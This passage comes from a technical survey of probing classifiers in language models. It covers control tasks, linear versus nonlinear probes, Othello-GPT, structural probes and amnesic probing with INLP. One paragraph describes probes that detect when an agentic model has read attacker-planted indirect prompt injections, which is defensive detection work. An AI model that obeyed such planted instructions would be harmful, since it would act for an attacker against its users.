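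The effect is also the reverse of ELMo's, where an untrained network made random labels easier to learn rather than harder. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset everything. They also trained each probe for only one pass through the data. Their MLP evidently hadn't learned to recognise the words, since it reached 47.9% on real tags from the random network, when recognising the words would have been enough for about 90%.

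Control accuracy depends on both how much the probe can store and how easily it can identify the word from the vector. When a researcher compares two probes on the same vectors, which was Hewitt and Liang's main use for selectivity, any difference in control accuracy must come from the probes. Comparing the selectivity of two layers or two networks is a serious problem, because a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise.

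In experiments by Wang and colleagues on two Pythia models, the control scores hardly changed during training, so for many of the twelve properties the selectivity curve was the accuracy curve shifted down by a constant. Using raw scores instead of selectivity to find the moment of fastest learning changed their conclusion about its timing for only one property in each model.

Selectivity was negative throughout training for dependency length and depth. A researcher who took this to mean that the probe had memorised its answers would mistakenly discard both properties. The probe can't simply have memorised a label for each word, or it would do about as well on the real labels as on the random ones. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting any property with negative selectivity.

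### Controls for other shortcuts

Assigning a random label to each word type controls for one shortcut, recognising the word. Researchers who study current language models often worry about a different shortcut, and several have changed the control to test for it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas took the vector at each step of a model's written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the vectors.

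Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by inferring a vector's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. One gives every vector at the same position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang do for words. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which keeps each position's true success rate but leaves nothing else to learn. They scored the probes by AUROC, averaged over 25 tasks. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is guessing).

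| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes did better than chance on both controls, so position does provide a shortcut. The random labels measure how well a probe could exploit position if position determined the answer, while the shuffled labels measure how much it can gain from position as things are, which is only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing. The shuffled labels are therefore the relevant control for judging how much of the 0.836 comes from the shortcut.

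The shuffled control could also address the complaint about ambiguity. For parts of speech, the equivalent would be to shuffle the real tags among all the tokens of each word type. "Run" would be tagged as a noun as often as before, but the sentence would no longer show which tokens were nouns. The best possible probe would give each word its most frequent tag and score about 90%, so a linear probe with 97.2% on ELMo would have a selectivity of around 7 points instead of 26. This selectivity is close to what a control function measures, because it reflects what the vector adds to the word's identity. But the shuffled control would no longer show how much a probe can memorise, which is the other purpose of a control task.

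Wang and colleagues used a similar idea as a plain baseline. One of their probes reads the last token before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The probe gets 93% right. A lookup table that uses only the token's identity, much like the solver Pimentel and colleagues described, gets 84.7%, and always guessing the more common answer gets 66.9%. The probe's lead over the lookup table is a much better indication of what the network adds than its lead over guessing.

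A probe trained to tell two collections of text apart can use any difference between them as a shortcut. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The method trains a linear probe to distinguish the suspect questions from ones the model hasn't seen. If the two sets differ in topic, style or date, the probe can separate them without relying on the model's memory of the questions.

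Braun's control is a second probe that receives only surface features: averaged word vectors from before the first layer, short character sequences, simple counts such as length, and statistics from an unrelated language model. The *excess separability* is the amount by which the first probe outperforms this one. He also repeats the procedure with random labels, which should give no excess separability.

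He then tested the method on simulated vectors constructed so that there was nothing to find. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% should give false positives about 5% of the time. The rate was 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. The control probe did worse as the number of features grew, which widened the main probe's lead, so the size of the control, an arbitrary choice, determined the finding.

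The same difficulty affects every subtraction of this kind, including the gain and selectivity, because a control score comes from a trained probe and has its own error. Braun removed this particular bias by looking at how accuracy changes from layer to layer, so that the control score cancels out. His method needed a correction for surface differences, which he estimated from the unseen questions. On real models, that correction varied more from one estimate to the next than the random fluctuation it was supposed to help him see past. When he took this into account, his one significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745, and he reports no evidence of contamination.

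### When a control may not apply

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta and colleagues, is about why language models fail at questions such as how many times the letter "p" occurs in "apple". They trained linear probes to predict the count from the vectors of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They ran no control task, arguing that memorising can't help a probe because no word occurs in both the training and the test data.

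The standard control would be uninformative for words the probe has never seen. Wang and colleagues ran controls in this situation, for probes that predict how common a word or sequence of words is. They drew a random value for each word, pair or triple and kept the training and test sequences separate. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, which gives a negative R². Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control's, so it came out higher than the real probe's score. For example, a real R² of 0.30 and a control R² of −0.10 would give a selectivity of 0.40, and the extra 0.10 would mean nothing.

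Using different words for training and testing doesn't rule out every shortcut, however. Language models split many words into pieces, and in two of the three experiments by Datta and colleagues, the probe reads a vector for a whole word or prompt. The training and test words could still share pieces such as "-ing", and the probe could use what it had learned about those pieces.

The split also doesn't show whether the network has counted the letters or has only kept enough information about the spelling for the probe to count them. A linear probe can add up evidence from several directions in the vector and apply the same sum to new words. Testing for this would require a control with a random rule about spelling, such as a random weight for each letter, instead of a random label for each word. If a probe learned such a rule as easily as the real count, it would be doing the counting itself.

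### Networks with a known answer

Most of these arguments concern networks in which nobody knows what the vectors encode, so we can't check whether a control gives the right answer. The two-bit example is small enough to check. Suppose we treat the four combinations of *a* and *b* as four word types and give each one a random label, 0 or 1. The 16 possible labelings are equally likely. A linear probe can learn 14 of them perfectly and gets 75% on the other two, so its average control accuracy is 96.9%. The MLP learns all 16 perfectly, so its average is 100%.

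| Probe | Network | Accuracy on XOR | Average control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Holds *a* and *b* | 75 | 96.9 | −21.9 |
| Linear | Holds *a* and the XOR | 100 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| MLP | Holds *a* and *b* | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| MLP | Holds *a* and the XOR | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The MLP probe has zero selectivity on both networks, which correctly indicates that its 100% accuracy on XOR isn't evidence about what either network represents. For the linear probe, selectivity ranks the two networks correctly, but so does plain accuracy, because the control score is the same for both. The network whose vector encodes the answer explicitly gets a selectivity of only 3.1 points, because with four word types even a linear probe can memorise nearly any set of labels.

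A convincing test would do the same at a realistic size, using pairs of networks that receive the same text. One network in each pair would store the property in a known form, and the other would keep only the words from which a probe could work it out. Researchers could then apply control tasks, control functions, codelength and the other methods to both networks, and see which methods reveal the difference and which indicate a difference where there is none.

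Controlling the training data isn't enough to separate the probe from the representation. Braun describes an exact way to control it, which is to split a pool of questions at random, train on one half and withhold the other, so that the two halves can't differ systematically as text. He also ran his method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, and found no trace of that training. Nobody knows whether those models' vectors carry such a trace, so the method may have missed it or there may have been none.

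Simulated vectors have known content, but they can be unrealistically clean. In Braun's simulations, the surface feature he used for his correction was exactly the one that made the questions differ. In real text, he had only a rough substitute for that feature. When he made the simulated feature a similarly poor substitute, the variation in his correction grew about twentyfold, and the problem he had seen with real models also appeared in the simulation.

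## Do simple probes miss what a network encodes?

When an MLP probe succeeds, it may have learned part of the task itself. A linear probe is much less likely to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. But it succeeds only if the network stores the property in a form that a weighted sum can read. In the two-bit example, a linear probe scored 75% even though the network held all the information needed for the answer. Someone who used only linear probes could therefore wrongly conclude that a network doesn't encode a property.

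### What a linear probe takes for granted

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, argued that training does not push most layers to make a property linearly readable, because only the last layer feeds a linear classifier. A linear probe's failure on an intermediate layer, they wrote, "should not be equated to a failure to encode that property".

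They didn't recommend MLP probes either. An MLP's score depends on its architecture, so in their view it neither measures the total information nor shows how the network arranges it. If a probe can read tags from a recurrent layer but not from the word vectors below it, that doesn't prove that the tags depend on context. The word vectors may hold the tag in a form that only the recurrent layer, which also has the context, can decode.

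One alternative to a simple probe is to train a separate network to predict tags and measure how similar its layers are to the language model's. The measure, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. Two language models that differed only in their random starting weights scored about 0.64 out of 1, so that is roughly the highest score to expect. This method doesn't assume that the tag is linear in the vector, but it compares only linear combinations, so it could miss a property that the two networks store in different nonlinear forms.

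The opposing argument is that a positive result from a stronger probe is weaker evidence about the network. If a linear probe succeeds, the property varies along some direction in the vector, but if an MLP succeeds, the network may have stored only the information needed to compute the property. Both arguments can be right, since one is about the failures of linear probes and the other about the successes of MLPs. It is hard to decide whether a network encodes a property when an MLP can predict it and a linear probe can't.

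Researchers have also offered reasons to expect networks to store features linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that linear storage lets each neuron pick out the features it needs with a single matrix multiplication, though they leave a full explanation to later work. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to derive linear readability from the constraints of the architecture. Neither argument rules out exceptions, which matter for any method built on linear probes. For example, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses linear probes to erase properties from a network, but notes that this leaves open how to remove a property encoded nonlinearly.

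### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which a linear probe failed and an MLP succeeded comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on the moves made since it was placed.

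In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small Transformer with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4, and the network learned to predict the next one without seeing a board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It couldn't have memorised the games, because a second network, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

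They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. These are the probes' error rates, in per cent:

| Layer | Untrained network: linear | Untrained network: MLP-1 | Othello-GPT: linear | Othello-GPT: MLP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
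| 7 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error never fell below 20%, and it did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The MLP probe's error fell to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Two sceptical readings remained possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the first, that the probe may have computed the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the other, that a network with such tangled internal states hasn't really learned to represent the board. The untrained network is good evidence against the first reading in its strong form, because an MLP that could work out the whole board from the list of moves should have done much better than 25.5% there. But this baseline doesn't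 rule out that the MLP computed part of the board on the trained network.

### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues kept Othello-GPT and the linear probe but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. The linear probe's error was 9.1% after the first layer and 0.4% after the seventh, which is lower than the MLP reached on colours at any layer. (Their table assigns the 9.1% to the vectors before the first layer, but those hold only the latest move and its position in the game, which can't determine most of the board.) *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures and finds that a linear probe also succeeds on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

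A disc's colour and its ownership are related by XOR. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. If the network stores ownership and whose turn it is along separate directions, a linear probe can't read the colour, just as it couldn't compute XOR from two bits. An MLP probe can combine the two to recover the colour.

The linear probe's error rates fit this explanation. A probe that identified every empty square correctly but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 26.5% of all squares. The linear probe's error rates on the trained network were only a little lower, between 20.4% and 23.1%. It evidently learned which squares were occupied but not much about colour.

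The first sceptical reading was right about a small part of the result, because the MLP probably did compute the last step, from ownership to colour. The linear probe's failure did show that colour has no linear code, but it was a mistake to infer that the board has none. A researcher could have kept varying the probe's size or regularisation without discovering this mistake, because the failure came from the choice of labels rather than a limit of the probe.

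Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They illustrate it with a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The network's encoding looks nonlinear if the label is distance, but linear if the label is squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

A large gap between a linear probe and an MLP is therefore a good reason to try other labels. Relabelling may, however, move work from the probe into the labels. With "mine" and "yours", the researcher combines colour with turn. That is harmless in Othello-GPT, where the turn alternates from move to move, but an elaborate enough relabelling could make almost any vector look as if it had a linear code.

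Both groups also edited the network's vectors to test whether its predictions depended on the board they had decoded. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to change the vectors until the MLP probe reported a board with one disc flipped. Nanda and colleagues just added the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction. The network's predicted moves for the edited board contained an average of 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 with the MLP's edits and 0.10 with the linear ones. The MLP's edits worked nearly as well as the linear ones, so their success was no sign that a simpler description existed.

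It is harder to say how much of the linear probe's accuracy reflects real tracking of the game. On an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues' linear probe was right about 35% of the time, which is worse than always guessing "empty" and so no use as a baseline. Garg built a better one by measuring how much of the board is predictable without working out which discs change colour. He then computed the share of the remaining gap that each probe closed:

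share = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Garg's MLP probe for black and white had an accuracy of 0.89 and closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which implies a baseline of about 0.80. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 0.99 and closed 92%, and a nonlinear probe did no better on those labels. Garg concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with these relative labels. Part of the contrast arises because his MLP was much less accurate than the best one that Li and colleagues trained, which reached 0.983. With that accuracy and the same baseline, the MLP would have closed about 91% of the gap.

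### Structural probes and parsers

In Othello, two kinds of label gave opposite answers. Work on syntax trees shows that two linear probes can also disagree on the same labels. The *structural probe*, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for a whole tree instead of one word's parent. It starts from the number of steps between two words in the tree. In "Soon she was running the office", "the" is two steps from "running", by way of "office", and three steps from "Soon". The probe learns a matrix B so that the distance

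d(i, j) = ‖B*h*ᵢ − B*h*ⱼ‖

between two words' vectors, in practice squared, matches the number of steps between them. Joining all the words by the shortest possible set of links then gives a predicted tree.

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, saw no reason to invent a new method for this. They compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that learns the same distance function with the same number of weights. Only the training objective differs:

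loss = total length of the true tree − total length of the shortest tree

The parser's loss is zero when the true tree is the shortest one, so the parser mainly has to put linked words close together. The structural probe has to learn that "Soon" is further from "the" than "running" is.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a structural probe and a parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered a larger share of tree links, a standard measure for parsers, in seven languages, and led by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe scored higher in all nine languages on the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, a measure Hewitt and Manning had introduced. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the average difference shrank to 0.0006, in favour of the parser.

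Each method did best on the measure closest to its training objective. The structural probe missed a good deal of the English syntax that a linear map can recover from BERT, and finding it didn't require a more expressive probe. One reviewer objected that the parser's objective assumes the answer is a tree, so the parser can't show whether the network itself encodes trees. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances.

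White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked why syntax should be linear in the first place. They replaced the structural probe's distance with nonlinear versions that have the same number of weights, using functions called kernels. The most successful, the radial basis function (RBF), gives

squared distance = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B*h*ᵢ − B*h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. These are the percentages of tree links recovered from multilingual BERT:

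| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 41.6 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 44.5 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 61.7 |

The RBF probe was significantly better than the linear one in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, and note that the RBF formula resembles the one in BERT's attention heads.

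The conclusion doesn't follow, because the RBF distance always increases with the linear distance. With σ = 1, linear distances of 1, 2 and 3 become squared RBF distances of 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. The shortest tree depends only on the order of the distances, which is the same in both cases. For any matrix B, the linear and RBF probes therefore predict the same tree, so a linear probe can find every tree that an RBF probe can.

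The improvement must come from training. As White and colleagues note, the RBF distance can't exceed a fixed limit, so the probe concentrates on words that are close together. The parser's objective has a similar effect, and it too improved the links but lowered the rank correlation. The RBF probe had the best rank correlation in only two languages. The polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the order of the distances, so they are a better test of nonlinear encoding. The polynomial probe beat the linear one only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid probe did worse than the linear one in every language.

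Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, redesigned the nonlinear structural probes and again found the RBF version more effective than the linear one on BERT.

### Linear and nonlinear probes on current models

Researchers studying current models often train an MLP probe to check their linear one, and the MLP usually adds little. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether medical statements were true, on four language models and four styles of wording. The mean AUROC was 0.741 for linear probes and 0.763 for MLPs, and the MLP was clearly better in only one of the 16 combinations of model and style. In *MedProb* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images, switching from a linear probe to an MLP changed accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9%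 on Llama 3.2 11B Vision and from 81.4% to 81.6% on Qwen3-VL 8B. On the Qwen model, the switch lowered macro-F1, which counts rare answers as heavily as common ones, from 82.3 to 71.3.

An MLP can also help show that information is missing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) studied the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A linear probe scored only 0.066 at recovering spatial relations, such as "left of", from the last layer. An MLP scored 0.086, while a linear probe on a plain list of the caption's words scored 0.359. Together with a second test on individual words, this suggests that the last layer's vector has lost the relation in any practically usable form.

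Some properties seem to need a nonlinear probe. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on each of six language models, for a total of 72 cases. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier vectors, could read the answer in 61 of them. Adding a trained linear correction for each layer recovered one more, and an MLP recovered another five. No method could read the answer in the remaining five.

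These counts depend on a control with shuffled labels. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the MLP's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but with shuffled labels the figure was 88% to 99%. The test objects were new to the probe, so it can't have memorised their labels. The shuffled-label figure is probably high because there are few common colours and ten guesses cover most of them.

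In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), linear and MLP probes were about equally good at finding directions for steering Llama 3 8B towards a persona, except that the MLP was about 50% better at amplifying one of them.

Researchers ran most of these comparisons as side experiments to justify a linear probe they had already chosen, so the results are limited evidence that the network encoded nothing nonlinearly. A result where an MLP scores lower than a linear probe is especially uninformative. Since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, an MLP with enough hidden units can copy any linear probe. If it scores lower, it failed to learn a function it could represent, and a larger dataset or better settings might change the result.

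### Detecting a property and explaining a network

Hall Maudslay and colleagues write that a probe differs from a model for the task itself mainly in the researcher's intent. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) takes the same view, and *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) describes probes and other supervised models as "mathematically equivalent" but used for different goals.

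A probe used for detection can be as complex as needed, as long as it is accurate on new cases. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect when a language model has read instructions that an attacker planted in its input. Linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.964 on held-out data, and MLPs scored lower. That is enough reason to deploy the linear probe, however the network encodes the information.

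Simple probes may also generalize better to unfamiliar data. *Activations as Features* (2025) trained linear and MLP probes on vectors from three language models to grade essays on topics missing from the training data. The MLPs roughly matched the linear probes on overall quality and content but did markedly worse on the other traits.

Testing a probe on new data of the same kind can overstate how well it works on other data. In the study of medical statements, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.780 on textbook wording to 0.704 on the wording of clinical notes, and the MLP's fell from 0.807 to 0.743. Both drops were larger than the difference between the two probes on either wording.

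A probe can generalise well and still be misleading evidence about the network. The MLP that predicted black and white discs was right on 98.3% of squares in held-out data, which is accurate enough for anyone who only needs to know a disc's colour. But its success suggested that Othello-GPT encodes colour nonlinearly, when a linear code for ownership explains the same result.

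## Does the network use what a probe can decode?

Editing Othello-GPT's vectors gave evidence that the network relies on its encoded board to choose a move, which decoding the board alone could not have shown.

Some researchers conclude that no choice of probe can show whether a network uses a property that the probe can decode. A probe trains after the network has finished training, and its training doesn't involve the network's own predictions. A property can therefore be easy to decode, even with a highly selective linear probe, without affecting anything the network does.

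### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a given property was useless, then probed for that property. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took MultiNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is the same in every remaining pair, so it can't help a network choose the answer. They built similar *control datasets*, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

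For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full collection, where the property varied. They then trained an MLP-1 probe with 200 hidden units on each network. These are the probe's accuracies for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence (guessing gives 50%):

| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
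|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pre-trained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | Pre-trained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pre-trained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe's accuracy changed by less than a point depending on whether the property could help with the task. Much of the accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors, but even without them the probe did better than guessing. The rules for selecting sentences agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the control datasets probably still contained some sentences with the other tense or number.

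Ravichander and colleagues avoided this weakness with an artificial task whose "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b. One string followed from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c into some strings, somewhere after the first letter, and trained a probe to detect it. The network scored 100% on its own task in all four versions.

| Version | Strings that received a c | Probe accuracy |
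|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half of all strings | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises beginning with a | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses beginning with a | 91.1 |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the second follows from the first | 100.0 |

The c reveals the answer in the full version but is useless in the noise version, where the probe still detected it 90.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for guessing.

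A less expressive probe would not have solved the problem, because probes with one or two layers and between 10 and 1,000 hidden units all did well above chance. The larger ones weren't consistently better. Shrinking the network did lower the probe's accuracy, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, so a network with spare capacity evidently keeps information that it doesn't need.

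### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the network's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's word predictions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*. Then *w* · *h*′ = 0, so this probe has nothing left to read.
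3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, delete its directions too, and continue until a new probe does no more than a point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the changed vectors and measure the drop in accuracy.
5. Delete the same number of random directions from the original vectors and measure that drop as well.

Steps 1 to 3 are an existing algorithm called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). If deleting the property did more damage than deleting random directions, Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT was using what they removed. To check this, they also gave the correct label back as an extra vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

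These are the results for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Each vector has 768 numbers.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words: original | Words: random deletion | Words: property deleted | Words: label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
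| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Deleting information about the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 4. Accuracy fell most on function words. With the word hidden from BERT, accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The starts and ends of phrases were easy to decode, yet deleting that information slightly improved word prediction. They are the clearest case here of a property that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use, at least in the last layer.

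The drop for dependency labels is the largest in the table, but it is weak evidence that the network uses them. The procedure deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. When the word was hidden, the count of deleted directions reached 820, more than the vector has, and the targeted and random deletions both left accuracy at 4.7%.

Elazar and colleagues found no relation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from deleting it (rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87). But raw accuracy is a poor way to compare these properties because their label frequencies differ so much. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, yet it beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. Ranking the same six properties by this margin instead gives a correlation with the damage of 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either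 correlation, so the results show that a network may not use a property a probe can decode, but not that decodability is unrelated to use.

### A removal is only as thorough as its probe

Probe expressivity matters again in step 3, because the procedure stops when a *linear* probe fails. This is a reasonable stopping point at BERT's last layer, where Elazar and colleagues treat the matrix that scores the possible words as the only part of the network that uses the vectors, and that matrix is also linear. Vectors from earlier layers also pass through nonlinear networks. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had presumably rebuilt the tags from information that a linear probe couldn't decode.

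Elazar and colleagues also write that if a probe does no better than chance, the network can't be using the information. This holds only if the part of the network that reads the representation is no more powerful than the probe. No linear probe could tell black discs from white ones in Othello-GPT, so INLP would have found little to delete, but an MLP could still have read the colour.

Many studies use a shorter version of the test that deletes only the one direction a probe has found. Jiang showed in June 2026 that this often removes nothing from the representation. His small networks learned three tasks in which they had to keep track of a changing state:

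- *Parity*: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even
- *S₃*: the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements
- *Dyck*: how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence

The state is also the answer that each network has to give, so there is no doubt that it needs the property.

After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed vectors. On Dyck, in the first layer of a Transformer, both probes scored 1.000. On Parity, in the last layer of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention), the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, each trained four times, 58 of the 60 new probes scored within 0.02 of the original.

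Jiang explains this with a vector that stores the same bit *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if its next layer reads the first copy and is unchanged if that layer reads the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs *y*, because the second copy remains after the deletion.

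In Jiang's experiments, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy on Dyck when one direction was deleted, but no more than 5% on Parity and S₃. An appendix gives larger drops on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The networks had to report the state, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the small drops that they didn't use it.

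Full INLP led to the opposite conclusion. In nine of the ten combinations for Parity and S₃, it removed between 78% and 98% of the network's accuracy above chance, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. A large drop was expected in most of these cases because the layer was the network's last. Results for the tenth combination, Mamba on Parity, varied widely between training runs. In one run, 23 deletions reduced a new linear probe to chance, but the network still solved the task, perhaps because the state remained in a nonlinear form.

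Larger models are harder to test. On fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 deletions. These models' 768-dimensional layers held the state more redundantly than the small networks' 128-dimensional layers.

### Removal can damage other features

INLP can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use unrelated features even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's directions then damages those unrelated features too.

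In an example with invented numbers, each of four people has a vector with one number for profession and one for gender. The sign of each number indicates that person's profession or gender.

| Person | Profession before | Gender before | Profession after deletion | Gender after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

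A profession classifier that uses only the first number gets all four people right and ignores gender. A gender probe could likewise use only the second number. But a support vector machine, the kind of linear probe that Elazar and colleagues trained, chooses the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest points. The gap is 2 if the probe uses gender alone and √5, or about 2.24, if it gives weight 1 to profession and 2 to gender, so the probe uses both. Deleting the probe's direction produces the last two columns, where the profession classifier no longer works for A or B.

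Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender. Deleting a random direction from a long vector does little harm, so that control wouldn't reveal the mistake. Giving the gender label back and retraining the classifier wouldn't reveal it either, because the classifier could add 1 for a positive label and subtract 1 for a negative one, and so get all four professions right.

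Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a property, so the classifiers couldn't learn to rely on it, and then applied INLP. In one task, detecting contradictions in MultiNLI, the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the property and the task label were correlated in INLP's training data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

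Stopping INLP earlier did not reliably help. On an artificial text task, a classifier partway through INLP depended on the property more than it had originally. The problem arises because the property is correlated with other features, and such correlations are common in language. Elazar and colleagues themselves warn that their probes may rely on features that merely accompany the property.

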